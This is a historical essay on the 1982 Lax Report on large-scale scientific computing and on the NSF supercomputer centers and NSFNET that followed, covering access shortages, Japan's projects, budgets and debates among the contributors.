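# The 1982 Lax Report and US public investment in academic supercomputing

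## University computing before 1982 and why the panel was called

The Lax Report, formally the *Report of the Panel on Large-Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (1982), is a study of scientific computing in the United States by fifteen scientists and engineers. Peter Lax, a mathematician at New York University, chaired the panel. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that pays for much of American academic research, sponsored the study. The panel found that most university researchers had no practical way to use the fastest computers of the day, and it asked for a national program to give them access. NSF set up supercomputer centers at universities in 1985 and 1986 and built a network to reach them. This history is relevant to the renewed debate over how much computing a government should supply for AI research outside the big companies.

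A supercomputer is one of the fastest scientific computers available at a given time. In 1982 these were the "Class VI" machines, chiefly the Cray-1 from Cray Research and the Cyber 205 from Control Data. In an appendix to the Lax Report, Lawrence Lee of NSF put the Cray-1 at 88 megaflops (million arithmetic operations per second) and the Cyber 205 at 400. Few institutions could afford one, so researchers shared them and asked for hours of computer time, which people in the field called "cycles".

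Most of those hours went into simulation. The equations for air flowing over a wing, or for hot gas held in a magnetic field, are usually too hard to solve on paper. A computer can divide space and time into small steps and calculate approximate values for each, and a faster machine with more memory allows finer steps and fewer simplifications. Weapons designers, weather forecasters and code-breakers depended on this work. Engineers used Class VI machines to design the wings of the Boeing 767 and the Airbus 310, and the panel credited such methods with an airfoil that had 40 percent less drag than its predecessor. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a simulation at Los Alamos National Laboratory showed where the worrying hydrogen in the reactor had come from.

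The work required a lot of computer time. John Killeen of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described programs that test whether the plasma in a fusion device will stay confined. One run took about half an hour on a Cray-1, and finding a trend took hundreds of runs.

### The retreat of the 1970s

NSF started a program in 1956 to equip universities with computers for general educational use. *Funding a Revolution* (National Research Council, 1999) puts the program's spending at $66 million between 1958 and 1970, while *NSF helps advance computer research* (Physics Today, 1983) gives a figure of $72 million for 184 universities between 1959 and 1972. NSF ended the program in 1972.

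At about the same time, IBM stopped giving universities its generous discounts. The panel attributed this to pressure from the Justice Department and IBM's competitors, without elaborating. The pressure was real. Reason's *IBM* (1974) counts a dozen antitrust suits filed against the company since 1968, including suits by the Justice Department and Control Data.

According to the panel, large campus computing facilities then declined as activity moved to national laboratories and industry. Its clearest evidence was that no American campus had a CDC 7600, Control Data's machine and the most advanced scientific computer of the early 1970s. Researchers at several foreign universities and institutes could use one. Two decades later, in Colella's *An interview with Peter D. Lax* (2006), Lax still called the situation "intolerable". He said university scientists were in effect shut out unless they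 knew somebody at Los Alamos, Livermore or the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado. The weapons laboratories also required a security clearance, and Walsh (2010) points out in *Connecting Minds in a Multimedia Episteme* that few academics held one.

The dates fit the panel's account, but the end of the NSF program probably mattered less than the panel implied. The program's $72 million was spread among 184 universities, an average of about $390,000 each over fourteen years, which would not have bought a supercomputer. Funding was also shrinking before the program ended, from $10.6 million in 1968 to $6.6 million in 1970, according to the National Research Council. By 1977, Physics Today reported, NSF had found to its dismay that most of the centers it had helped start were doing administrative paperwork and classroom projects. If the program had survived, it might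 well have supported more of the same kind of work.

A university computing center could also decline because its paying users left, as happened at Lax's own institute. The Atomic Energy Commission, not NSF, had provided New York University with a CDC 6600, the predecessor of the 7600. In the interview with Colella, Lax remembered it as the last supercomputer to go to a university. Outside users, many of them fusion researchers, funded the center by paying for their hours. They left when the government built a dedicated computing network for fusion research, run from Livermore. Lax called that network the "deathblow". Part of the decline in university computing therefore came from a federal agency spending more on large-scale computing elsewhere.

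### Who owned the machines in 1982

An appendix to the Lax Report contains a partial inventory of Class VI machines around the world, including orders that buyers had announced. It covers 42 machines in the United States and 19 abroad. Sorted by owner, the American ones come out like this:

| Type of owner | Machines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies and government-funded laboratories | 26 | Los Alamos, Livermore, NASA, National Security Agency, NCAR |
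| Companies | 12 | Exxon, Chevron, Bell, Westinghouse |
| Universities | 4 | Minnesota, Colorado State, Purdue, Georgia |

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia used 11 of the 26 government machines for weapons research. Oil companies had five machines, and three other companies sold time to outside customers. Academics could have bought time from such companies, but few did, which the panel blamed on a lack of funds, the apparent price and poor network connections. Six of the 19 machines abroad were for universities in West Germany, Britain and France. All six were American-made, so European universities had, or would soon have, more American supercomputers than American universities did.

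The body of the report lists only two American universities with supercomputers, while the inventory lists four. Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois who contributed a paper to the appendices, counted three. The panel did not explain the difference, but it seems to reflect how far along each purchase was. A footnote names the Cray-1 at Minnesota and the Cyber 205 at Colorado State as machines with time available, and these are presumably the panel's two. Smarr, writing in September 1982, added Purdue, which had bought a Cyber 205. The inventory also includes Georgia, with a Denelcor HEP. Bill Buzbee of Los Alamos, who counted only machines in operation, found 38 in the United States, 25 of them in government laboratories, and 12 in other countries.

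Some supercomputers had unused time while leading scientists were pressing for access to one. The panel reasonably read this as a sign that the country had no plan, but it also means that the shortage was partly of connections and money, not only of machines.

### Smarr's "famine"

Smarr's "The Supercomputer Famine in American Universities" is the most vivid account in the Lax Report of how the shortage affected researchers. He wrote that astrophysicists who wanted to simulate black holes, supernovae or the birth of stars first went to Livermore and Los Alamos, where many became employees. Later they went to Munich, where the Max Planck Institute for Physics and Astrophysics had a Cray-1 that did no weapons work. Smarr named seven American astrophysicists, himself included, who had made long visits there in two years. Two of the seven worked at the weapons laboratories, and he wrote that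 even people with jobs next door to a Cray could often get more hours for astrophysics in Germany than at home. He later told Time that the Germans had been very gracious and that the arrangement was "somewhat ironic", because the machine was American.

Smarr objected to how researchers had to work on these visits as much as to the distance. A visit lasted from a few days to a few months, and the visitor had to cram a project into it, often working 100 hours a week on an unfamiliar system. Sometimes visitors had no chance to look at the output before going home. Smarr wanted researchers to be able to run a calculation, study the pictures, read, argue with colleagues and do a side calculation by hand before deciding what to compute next. To work this way, they needed the machine, or a good connection to it, where they lived.

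Smarr also cited "Teller's Rule," which he attributed to the physicist Edward Teller. It holds that the most challenging frontier problems need at least 100 hours on the fastest computer available. He wrote that there was virtually nowhere in the world an outside visitor could get that much Cray time in a year. At NCAR, whose computers were open to university researchers in the atmospheric sciences, even a request for more than five hours on the Cray-1 or the 7600 had to go before an advisory panel that met twice a year.

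Smarr acknowledged the limits of his evidence. He called most of his account of the flight from universities "anecdotal knowledge" from his own narrow field, and he granted that low salaries and a lack of job openings also drove people out. He also admitted that some groups had done fundamental work with a small computer and an attached array processor, a cheaper device for fast repetitive arithmetic, though most of his colleagues preferred a supercomputer. He had a stake in the outcome, since he wanted Illinois to have a Cray X-MP, a model due out the following year. His paper lists Illinois researchers, some 60 by his count, under a heading that already refers to a "CRAY X-MP Facility" at the university. He got a center there in 1985. The inventory supports the basic complaint, but neither Smarr nor the panel measured how many researchers had left or how much science had gone undone.

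### Two networks

If universities could not have supercomputers on campus, perhaps their researchers could use them remotely. The panel had two working examples of this to consider.

The ARPANET grew out of research on packet switching that the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, funded in the late 1960s and the 1970s. Packet switching breaks messages into small pieces and sends each separately through shared lines. According to the National Research Council, the network linked researchers at universities with DARPA funding, and other scientists gradually joined. People admired its mix of users. Kenneth Wilson, a Cornell physicist and member of the panel, wrote that a researcher on the ARPANET could broadcast a question far outside their own field and expect experts to reply. However, most academics had no connection to the network.

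The fusion network had taken away Lax's customers. The Atomic Energy Commission had convened a panel on computing for fusion in 1973, and a national center at Livermore followed in 1974. By 1982 the center had a CDC 7600 and two Cray-1s. Killeen's paper in the Lax Report describes how users reached them. Satellite links at 56 kilobits per second joined Livermore to Princeton, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and San Diego. Slower leased lines served smaller stations at 18 sites, each with a printer and up to 16 terminals, and researchers in some 35 places dialed in by telephone. A physicist could start a program from a distant terminal, watch the graphics as it ran, stop it and inspect the results. Killeen thought this made finding errors at least 100 times faster than with older methods.

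In 1982, no network offered both high capacity and service to all disciplines. The panel noted that people repeatedly cited the fusion network as the one to copy because of its capacity, and often mentioned the ARPANET because it served all disciplines.

### Japan's two projects

Worry about Japan made the matter urgent in Washington. The Japanese government was backing two separate computing projects, which American readers easily confused. Lee described both in the Lax Report.

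The National Super-Speed Computer Project began in January 1982 with about $200 million from Japan's trade ministry, MITI, and six manufacturers, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. Half of the work was on faster components, including alternatives to silicon, and half was on systems with as many as a thousand processors working in parallel. The goal was to build a machine by 1989 that would run a thousand times faster than current ones. That multiple may be overstated, because Lee gave the target as 10 gigaflops, which by his own table of speeds is about 114 times as fast as a Cray-1 and 25 times as fast as a Cyber 205.

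The Fifth Generation project was due to start in April 1982 and run for at least ten years, with a budget of about $500 million. It was an artificial intelligence project, in which MITI wanted to develop computers that could do 90 percent of the work of translating between languages, answer specialists' questions and write software from a description of what it should do. In 1983 Physics Today confused it with Japan's separate supercomputer project, and credited the Fifth Generation with the plan for a machine a thousand times faster than existing ones.

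Neither project put Japan ahead of the United States in the way the panel feared. The supercomputer project ended in a demonstration system rather than a product, and the Japanese machines that gave Cray serious competition came from the manufacturers' own commercial lines. The Fifth Generation project, which wound down in the 1990s, built parallel computers for logical inference but never produced the translators and automatic programmers. Nobody could know this in 1982, when Fujitsu was already promising a machine up to five times as fast as a Cray-1.

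### How the panel came about

By then, scientists in separate disciplines had been complaining about computing for several years. The Lax Report's 40-item bibliography includes studies of the needs of nuclear theory, solid-state physics, astronomy and ocean modeling. The most important to the panel was "Prospectus for Computational Physics", which a subcommittee under William Press delivered to NSF's physics advisers in March 1981. Wilson urged the panel to extend the Press report's plan, a network of national, regional and local computing systems, from physics to every field that used simulation.

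Lax told Colella that the idea for a report came from Kent Curtis, who headed computer science at NSF, and that Ettore Infante, a mathematician at the agency, strongly supported it. Lax could help because he sat on the National Science Board, which governs NSF. "So we made a stink," he said. According to the official account, in April 1982 a coordinating committee of NSF and the Defense Department requested a workshop on the problems and needs of large-scale computing.

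The workshop met at NSF in Washington on June 21 and 22, 1982, with over a hundred participants from universities, federal agencies, laboratories and computer makers. A smaller group met in Michigan in August to discuss the design of future machines. Eleven of the twelve organizing committee members were federal officials, including six from NSF, the agency that would receive much of the advice.

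Eleven of the panel's fifteen members worked at universities: Lax and Jacob Schwartz at New York University, and one each from Arizona, Berkeley, Caltech, Cornell, Harvard, Michigan, MIT, Pittsburgh and Texas. The other four came from NASA's Ames Research Center, Brookhaven National Laboratory, Livermore and NCAR. No computer maker had a member on the panel, although Cray Research sent four people to the workshop. Most of the members belonged to institutions that stood to gain from better access to supercomputers. Two of the rest, Killeen of Livermore and Walter Macintyre of NCAR, ran computing facilities that others wanted to copy.

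## What the Lax panel found and recommended

The panel's own text fills only about a dozen pages of the Lax Report. The rest consists of papers and letters from panel members and workshop participants, several of whom disagreed with the panel or with each other.

The panel identified two problems, one with access to existing supercomputers and the other with the development of future ones. Access was poor in every discipline, but worse in some than in others. Federal agencies had set up national computing facilities for fusion, atmospheric science and aerodynamics, so researchers in those fields could use a supercomputer, though only over limited networks. In fields where scientists had to pay for computing out of their own research grants, the panel called access "minimal". Students everywhere were unfamiliar with the machines.

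The other problem was that even the best machines were several orders of magnitude too small for work the panel considered urgent. Engineers could simulate a wing but not a whole aircraft, which would take a computer about 100 times as powerful. Buzbee made a similar estimate for nuclear accidents. The Los Alamos simulation of Three Mile Island took hours, and a reactor operator in an emergency would need the answer within minutes. Progress was also slowing. Buzbee estimated that supercomputers had become about 100 times faster in the 1960s and 10 times faster in the 1970s. They might gain less than that in the 1980s, because signals take time to travel through a machine and its components give off heat. Most of the experts expected further gains to come from parallel computers, in which many processors work on one problem at once.

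### The argument for public money

The panel began its case for paying for access by arguing that a supercomputer is a general scientific instrument that serves people in many fields, so no single project can justify buying one. If individual grants paid for computing, each scientist would have to weigh computer time against the salaries of assistants, and the panel thought that neither computing nor other large instruments could survive that competition. For fiscal 1983, Los Alamos set a rate of $422.50 per recorded hour on the time-sharing system that ran its Crays. At that rate, the 100 hours of "Teller's Rule" would have cost a researcher about $42,000.

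Robert Gillespie of the University of Washington, who had collected the views of faculty in five fields, noticed that the grant system also led researchers to buy small and medium-sized computers as a way of paying for their computing in advance. Federal grants paid for equipment but had no good way to cover running costs over many years. These purchases made sense for each grant, but they often failed to meet even the buyer's own needs, and they left less money for shared machines.

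As Gillespie pointed out, researchers could more easily use a grant to buy a small computer than to buy time on a distant large one. This helps to explain the unused hours at Minnesota and Colorado State, which the panel took as a sign that the country had no national plan. The unused hours support the case for a network and a computing allowance more than the case for buying more machines.

The panel argued that the market gave companies little incentive to develop future machines. Buzbee put the historical cost of developing a supercomputer of conventional design at $100 million. Only 50 of the current machines were in operation worldwide, all from two American companies. If each company had sold half of them, development alone would have cost $4 million per machine. A parallel computer would cost more, require entirely new software and take five to eight years to develop, and computer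 companies had quicker and safer ways to make money. As an example, the panel cited NASA's request for a very fast machine for aerodynamics. Neither of the two competing vendors could promise the performance, and both had tried to fit NASA's requirements to their existing products.

The last step, that the country needed what the market would not supply, had the weakest support. Buzbee warned that if another country took the lead, foreign customers might buy up the first two years of production, a foreign supplier might refuse to sell at all, and American makers of ordinary computers would lose the benefit of techniques first developed for supercomputers. He called these risks unacceptable but did not estimate how likely they were. On the benefits, Herbert Keller of Caltech and John Rice of Purdue wrote that accurate simulation of oil fields could increase the oil recovered by well over 10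 to 20 percent, which they valued at more than $100 billion. Oil companies would surely pay for that themselves, and the panel's inventory lists six machines that those companies had installed or ordered, five in the United States and one in Britain. Keller and Rice answered that no single commercial use promised enough profit to drive the development of a new machine. This is plausible, since the maker of a faster computer earns only its price while the gains spread over many industries, but the panel did not develop the argument.

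The worry about commercial motives has lasted. *Retrospective on the Lax Report* (Deelman, Dongarra and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware designed for the market as increasingly conflicting with the needs of scientific computing.

One participant, Control Data consultant Sidney Fernbach, thought the panel had its priorities wrong. After reading a draft in September 1982, he told NSF that the United States was falling behind Japan in planning the machines of the 1990s, but not in access or know-how. He wanted the government to order, by competitive bid and preferably before 1990, a 100-gigaflop computer, which by Lee's figures would be 250 times as fast as a Cyber 205. "Without this aim the paper is worthless," he wrote. The panel kept access first on its list and named no target machine. Fernbach seems to have been too confident about access, at least. Kenneth Wiberg, a Yale chemist who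 had just spent four weeks in Japan, reported that no American university could match the computing power available to chemists there.

### The four parts of the program

The panel asked for a national program, to start immediately, with four parts:

1. access for researchers, over fast networks, to regularly updated supercomputers and to experimental machines;
2. more research on the mathematics, software and algorithms that supercomputers need;
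3. training in scientific and engineering computing;
4. research and development for new supercomputers well beyond what the market would produce.

All four relied on a national network open to every discipline. The panel wanted it to connect government, industry and universities, including commercial computing centers, and to reach every supercomputer except those used for very specialized work. The technology already existed, so the panel saw no reason to wait. Wilson went further in a July memo to his fellow panelists, writing that the concept of the network was "a joke" without a minimum standard of access for every researcher doing serious large-scale computing. He proposed grants of $10,000 to $50,000 per principal investigator for connections, terminals, local graphics and remote computer time.

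The Lax Report gives good evidence for the second part. Buzbee described a calculation of how a simple plasma behaves at different temperatures and densities, which required many values of a complicated mathematical function. On an ordinary computer, the sensible method is to store these values in a table and look them up. But the Cray-1 was a vector machine, which is very fast at applying the same arithmetic to long rows of numbers and inefficient at looking things up. Scientists therefore replaced the table with a polynomial formula. The formula took many more operations, but the Cray could do them at full speed, and the calculation ran at about 90 million operations per second. It gave a melting temperature 20 percent below the accepted estimates.

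Keller and Rice gave an even starker example using Gaussian elimination, one of the most basic procedures in scientific computing, which solves systems of linear equations. They compared versions that differed in hand-tuning and in the compiler used (the program that translates a scientist's code into machine instructions). The fastest version ran 60 times faster than the slowest, a larger difference than the whole gain in hardware speed that Buzbee credited to the 1970s.

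The panel thought students had to train on real supercomputers because the design of the machine affected which methods worked well, although some of the mathematics could be taught without one. It described existing training of this kind as virtually nonexistent, and suggested fellowships, summer schools and special allocations of computer time for projects that included graduate students.

### Three routes to access

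The panel outlined three options for supplying the machines, and agencies could combine these options. The most expedient, and perhaps the cheapest, was to add capacity and staff at centers that already ran supercomputers well. Agencies could also put supercomputers in government laboratories that lacked them and give outside researchers access over the network. The third option was to establish new regional centers at selected universities.

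Los Alamos was eager for the first route. Buzbee and his colleague Dale Sparks wrote that the laboratory ran nearly all its computers around the clock, 363 days a year, with an operations staff of 76, and could connect new users within three to six months. NCAR already had more than 900 users from 80 institutions. The disadvantage was that the host stayed in charge. Los Alamos proposed that its own computing division manage the service, with no more than six advisers representing outside researchers. NCAR reserved 45 percent of its computer time for its own research, 45 percent for universities, and the rest for joint projects. It served only the atmospheric and related sciences.

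Wilson made the best case for putting machines at universities. New computers arrive with faults and unfinished software, and he thought a university was the best place to find and fix these problems. Faculty members had demanding problems to run, students could deal with the many small failures, and computer scientists could turn the missing software into thesis projects. The manufacturer would get a better product and might offer a discount in return. Several universities had already taken considerable financial risks to buy a supercomputer, and some had applied for federal help. NSF later relied mainly on university centers.

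Gillespie was more cautious. He thought linking universities to existing machines deserved serious comparison with buying another supercomputer. If the government did build new centers, he leaned toward centers for single disciplines, like NCAR, because scientists in the same field can judge each other's requests for computer time. He thought regional centers might work, but that somebody should first show a clear need for them.

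He also warned that simply adding computing funds to research grants would scatter the country's resources and leave every investigator to act as an entrepreneur. He was wary of small pilot projects too, calling "pilot" "sometimes a synonym for underfunded". Researchers who move to a new system have to learn it and rewrite programs that may have taken years to get right. Few will do that for a service that may soon close, so a pilot can fail and seem to prove that nobody wanted the service. Gillespie was thinking of the National Resource for Computational Chemistry, a shared center that the government had recently abolished. Wiberg called the center "a feeble effort" compared with what he had seen in Japan.

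The panel did not choose among the routes. It deliberately left organizational, programmatic and budgetary details to the agencies, saying only that they should study funding and allocation carefully. It asked for an interagency committee to coordinate the program and an advisory panel with members from government, universities and industry. Leaving out the details probably made the report easier for agencies with different missions to accept, but it left the hardest decisions open. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Supercomputers* (1986), a background paper for Congress, found that no agency had lead authority over advanced computing and that the interagency panels set up in 1983 had little power to carry out their recommendations.

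### What it would cost

Based on a survey by its members and the organizing committee, the panel estimated that the country was spending between $5 million and $10 million a year on basic research in algorithms, software and computer architecture, and between $20 million and $40 million a year on advanced development of new supercomputers. These figures cover public and private money but not the cost of buying or running machines. The panel considered this spending too low. For comparison, it cited the $150 million needed to develop one new fast computer of conventional design and the $200 million for Japan's supercomputer project.

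The comparison with Japan is misleading because it sets annual US spending against the total for a Japanese project of about eight years. That project averaged around $25 million a year, no more than the panel's low estimate for the United States. Japanese manufacturers were also spending their own money on commercial supercomputers, so the true gap is hard to judge, but the panel's figures do not show that Japan was outspending the United States.

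The only detailed budget in the Lax Report comes from the working group on future machines, led by Schwartz and James Browne of the University of Texas. The group wanted a computer a thousand times as powerful as existing ones by about 1990. Teams from universities, industry and government laboratories would first build small versions of promising parallel designs, and the best designs would then become full commercial prototypes.

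| Purpose ($ million) | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research and evaluation | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Small-scale demonstrations | 15 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Commercial prototypes | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| All three | 25 | 32 | 44 | 55 | 70 |

The total is $226 million over five years. The group planned to run up to five demonstration projects at once, each averaging no more than $5 million a year, and no more than two prototypes. It also named ten candidate projects, including one at Browne's university and one at Schwartz's. Of the 15 people at the group's meeting in Michigan, six came from universities or companies with a candidate on the list. They knew the field, but they were also estimating the cost of their own research. Fernbach, commenting on the plan, thought most of the university designs were very similar and wanted a manufacturer in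 charge.

The Lax Report gives no comparable budget for access, although access came first among its recommendations. Wilson warned the panel in July that none of the sums being discussed would come close to giving university researchers as much computing per person as their colleagues had at Los Alamos and Livermore.

### Who should get the computer time

Wilson doubted that any purchase would end the complaints. He wrote that theorists can saturate any computer, however powerful. Once it is full, jobs wait in line and people ask for a bigger one. He questioned spending $100 million on capacity if just as many people would complain as after spending $10 million.

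His reasoning rests on how fast simulations grow. Suppose a researcher divides a cube of gas into 100 steps along each side, which makes a million grid points. To see details half as large, the researcher doubles the number of steps in each of the three dimensions:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

The grid now has eight million points and requires at least eight times as much work. Wilson noted that the increase is usually much larger. For example, a simulation that moves through time often needs shorter time steps on a finer grid, and halving the time step raises the factor to 16.

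By the same arithmetic, a supercomputer improves results by less than it increases speed. Wilson took a supercomputer to be about ten times as fast as the kind of attached array processor his group used at Cornell. On a three-dimensional grid, ten times the speed makes the spacing only about 2.2 times finer (the cube root of ten). In a statistical simulation, where the work grows with the square of the accuracy, it makes the answer about 3.2 times more accurate.

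Wilson therefore proposed dividing the supply of computing in two. Every qualified theorist would have free use of small local computers, cheap enough that the government could keep adding them as they filled up. Nobody would ration this time, so students could experiment and professors would not have to write applications. Supercomputers would go to a few programs that needed a whole machine, perhaps for a week. Each program had to be ready to run, with all the preparation that could be done on small machines already finished. It also needed a reasonable chance of producing useful results in the time allotted, and scientific priority, for instance because a workshop had found that the lack of its result was holding up a field. Wilson wanted the criteria strict enough that an accepted program would run quickly.

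This arrangement would have been hard for someone like Smarr, who preferred large machines and wanted to work on one all year, alternating between computing and thinking. Smarr also had an example that did not fit Wilson's division well. Physicists studying the force that binds quarks together had used CDC 7600s at Los Alamos to simulate a small patch of space and time. The machines' memory and speed limited them to a lattice of 5 × 5 × 5 × 10, or 1,250 points. Doubling it in all four dimensions would take 20,000 points, so even the exploratory stage of such work could need a large machine. Smarr thought scientists should be able to choose the tool that suited them, and that because of poor access, no one could see what they would choose.

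Wilson made the stronger argument about rationing, since no budget could give every theorist a Cray. His plan for the small machines is less convincing. If theorists can fill any computer, they can also fill any number of cheap ones. He was counting on falling chip prices, but he did not say what it would cost to meet that demand.

### Artificial intelligence

The panel left artificial intelligence out of its recommendations. The working group on future machines discussed AI mainly to explain why it was leaving it off its list of supercomputer applications. The group had in mind expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge, stored as facts and rules. It thought AI's algorithms and user interfaces differed so much from those of numerical simulation that AI deserved separate consideration. It also believed researchers understood too few AI problems well enough to justify very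 large computers.

Even so, the group expected the two fields to need much of the same technology. Researchers had found that proving theorems and checking programs for errors took enormous amounts of computing, and the group predicted that parallel supercomputers would greatly speed up work on AI. AI programs of the time ran on machines with a tenth to a hundredth of a supercomputer's power, and the group saw a need to consider scaling them up. It suggested a separate study panel to examine what AI could mean for national security and the economy, and whether private investors would meet the country's security needs without government help.

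Buzbee wrote that if the government started a research program on supercomputers, it should include machines for AI from the beginning rather than wait for another panel.

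## The NSF supercomputer centers and NSFNET

The Lax panel left the organization and budget to the agencies. Kent Curtis, the NSF official whom Lax credited with the idea for the report, led NSF's response as chair of a working group directed by Marcel Bardon, the head of NSF's physics division. In July 1983 the group finished a 35-page plan, Bardon and Curtis's *A National Computing Environment for Academic Research* (1983).

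The Office of Technology Assessment lists its six recommendations. NSF should support up to ten supercomputer centers within three years, improve local computing facilities, and pay for networks linking universities and laboratories to the centers and to each other. It should also fund research and training in computer design, mathematics and software, coordinate with other programs, and appoint an advisory committee. The Lax panel had outlined three ways to provide access to supercomputers without choosing one, and the call for proposals for new centers largely settled that choice.

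The plan went to an interagency council that the White House science office had told to produce a government-wide policy. The council already had a supercomputer panel, formed in January 1983, with working groups on procurement, access and research. The procurement group's report, *Recommended Government Actions to Retain U.S. Leadership in Supercomputers* (Decker, Deskin et al., 1983), had different priorities from NSF's. It called for American companies to build a machine at least 200 times as powerful as a Class VI machine within the decade, and for the government to guarantee the purchase of at least three of each system that met the goal. Sidney Fernbach, the Control Data consultant, had demanded something similar of the Lax panel. Better access for university researchers was the sixth of the report's nine recommendations, although a separate group was working on access.

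Physics Today reported that the council was to give Congress a program "in the hundred million dollars range" for fiscal 1985. In February 1984, NSF's controller, Edward Hayes, wrote the memo that set up an Office of Advanced Scientific Computing. The initiative had only $6 million for fiscal 1984, and NSF requested $20 million for 1985. Neal Lane, the physicist who chaired the office's advisory committee, wrote in Physics Today's *Launching a national program for scientific computing* (1984) that this fell "far short of the perceived need".

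Congress more than doubled the request, to $41.46 million, so that NSF could open more centers, open them sooner, and cover the cost of taking over a computer from NASA. *Report of the Task Force on the Future of the NSF Supercomputer Centers Program* (Bement, Kollman and colleagues, 1995), the source of these details, is usually called the Hayes report because the same Edward Hayes chaired the task force.

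### Buying time on existing machines

NSF began by buying time on other organizations' supercomputers, an approach close to the one the Lax panel had called most expedient. In July 1984 it funded Purdue, the University of Minnesota and Boeing Computer Services in Seattle. It later added Colorado State, AT&T Bell Laboratories and Digital Productions, a company that made computer graphics for films. According to the Hayes report, this phase supplied over 5,000 hours of computer time, and more than 200 projects at 80 institutions took part.

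NSF had allocated far more supercomputer time than researchers used. The Office of Technology Assessment counted 22,000 hours allocated and 5,000 used in fiscal 1985. Jennings, Farber and colleagues (1986) reported in *Computer Networking for Scientists* that by the end of the calendar year, about 800 users had received 30,000 hours and used a little over 9,000.

Lane had blamed the idle machines of 1984 on researchers' unfamiliarity with them and on the way computing centers recovered their costs. NSF was now paying, so cost no longer explained the gap. Users still had to learn an unfamiliar system and adapt their programs, and most connected through basic terminals over telephone lines. Use was also rising, to more than 1,000 hours a month by late 1985. The slow start is therefore a poor measure of researchers' demand for computing, but it supports Robert Gillespie's warning to the Lax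 panel that a short trial could make a useful service look unwanted.

### The five centers

NSF chose four centers in 1985 and added Pittsburgh in 1986.

| Center | Who ran it | Early machines |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell Theory Center | Cornell University | IBM 3084 with attached array processors |
| John von Neumann Center, near Princeton | Consortium of 13 universities | Cyber 205, then ETA-10 |
| San Diego Supercomputer Center | GA Technologies, with a consortium of 19 institutions | Cray X-MP/48 |
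| National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) | University of Illinois | Cray X-MP/24, then X-MP/48 |
| Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | Carnegie Mellon, University of Pittsburgh and Westinghouse | Cray-1S from NASA, then X-MP/48 |

Larry Smarr and Kenneth Wilson, who had both contributed to the Lax Report, each led a center, Smarr as the first director at Illinois and Wilson at Cornell. Wilson's center resembled the plan he had given the panel, using array processors instead of a Cray and serving a few users with very large problems. Creative Computing (1985) reported that IBM, which did not make supercomputers, had pledged $30 million in equipment and staff time to learn about parallel processing at Cornell.

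NSF expected to spend about $200 million on the five centers over five years, with roughly $40 million for a typical center. New Jersey, private companies and the member universities committed another $39.3 million to the von Neumann Center, and California gave the San Diego center $1 million a year. In 1986 NSF was still projecting 11 to 13 centers with two systems each, at a cost of $300 million to $500 million within five years, but the number of centers never exceeded five.

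Researchers applied to a center for computer time, and a board of experts in computational science judged the requests. The boards mainly considered whether the method was sound and the amount of time reasonable. They mostly relied on the review from the applicant's existing grant, from NSF or another agency, to judge the value of the science.

Gordon Bell, the computer designer who headed NSF's new computing directorate, compared two ways of dividing time on a four-processor Cray X-MP. In papers from 1986 and 1987, collected in his *CISE NSF Centers for ASC division* (2017), he calculated that the machine could give about 100 projects an hour a day each, a subsidy of about $100,000 per project, or 640 users an hour a week each, worth about $15,000 per user. An hour a day comes to about 350 hours a year, well above the 100 hours of "Teller's Rule", but Bell found that only one or two NSF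 users were getting that much.

Bell also doubted that the largest machines were always the best purchase. New "mini-supercomputers" cost around $500,000, against $10 million to $20 million for a large central machine, and did about as much arithmetic per dollar. They were slower, but a 15-minute job on a shared Cray typically took two hours to come back because users had to wait their turn. A machine an eighth as fast could return the answer just as soon if the researcher had it to themselves. Bell thought NSF needed to define which work belonged at the centers. Like Wilson in 1982, he wanted most researchers to have good smaller machines.

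The von Neumann Center took the largest technical risk, which contributed to its closure. With NSF's encouragement, it had planned around the ETA-10, a new supercomputer from an offshoot of Control Data. The offshoot failed in 1989. NSF then reviewed the center and found other serious problems. It rejected the center's request for $70 million over five years, according to The Scientist's *NSF Supercomputer Program Looks Beyond Princeton Recall*. The other four centers won five-year renewals of about $14 million a year each, 40 percent more than before, according to The Scientist's *Supercomputer Installations Gearing Up For Next Decade*.

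### NSFNET

Most users lived far from a center, so the centers needed a network. In December 1984 a panel advising NSF's computing office proposed building one in two steps. NSF would first connect researchers to the supercomputers and to each other, then create a fast network for all academic research.

In 1986, Dennis Jennings, who ran NSF's networking program, and his colleagues described the planned NSFNET as a "network of networks". Researchers' computers would connect to campus networks, which would connect to regional networks or to networks run by the supercomputer centers' consortia. Those would connect to a national backbone joining the five centers and NCAR. In October 1985, NSF had also agreed with the Defense Department's research agency to add about 40 sites to the ARPANET so that NSF's supercomputer users could use it.

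The networks needed common rules, called protocols, to work together. NSF chose TCP/IP, which the ARPANET used. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each machine an address and passes packets of data between different kinds of networks. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) checks that the packets arrive complete and puts them in order. No manufacturer owned TCP/IP, and many campuses already ran it on their local networks.

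The fusion network, which many of the Lax panel's informants had wanted to copy, was a poor basis for this. Its special-purpose software worked badly with the newer graphics workstations, and Jennings and colleagues reported that the Department of Energy was looking for a way to move the network to TCP/IP. The San Diego center adopted the fusion protocols anyway, because they suited the Livermore operating system on its Cray, and had to plan its own conversion. NSF planned to switch later to a set of international standards, but these never displaced TCP/IP.

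The first backbone, in 1986, ran at 56 kilobits per second, the same speed as the fusion network's satellite links. Merit, a network organization of Michigan universities, took over the backbone in 1987 with IBM and the telephone company MCI. It raised the speed to 1.5 megabits per second in 1988 and began moving to 45 megabits in 1991. With no other traffic, fetching one 64-bit number for each point of a million-point simulation would take about 19 minutes on the first backbone, 41 seconds on the second and less than two seconds on the third.

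Supercomputer use soon made up only part of NSFNET's traffic. The ARPANET's designers had set out to share distant computers, but Jennings and colleagues concluded that its main benefit had been sharing information. The same happened with NSFNET. In March 1987 Bell wrote that NSFNET already reached other databases and should serve the whole research community. NSF barred purely commercial traffic from the backbone, and companies built their own networks. NSF retired the backbone in April 1995, once commercial networks could carry the traffic, and kept a faster experimental network for the supercomputer centers and other research users. By then programmers at the Illinois center had written Mosaic, the browser that made the World Wide Web popular.

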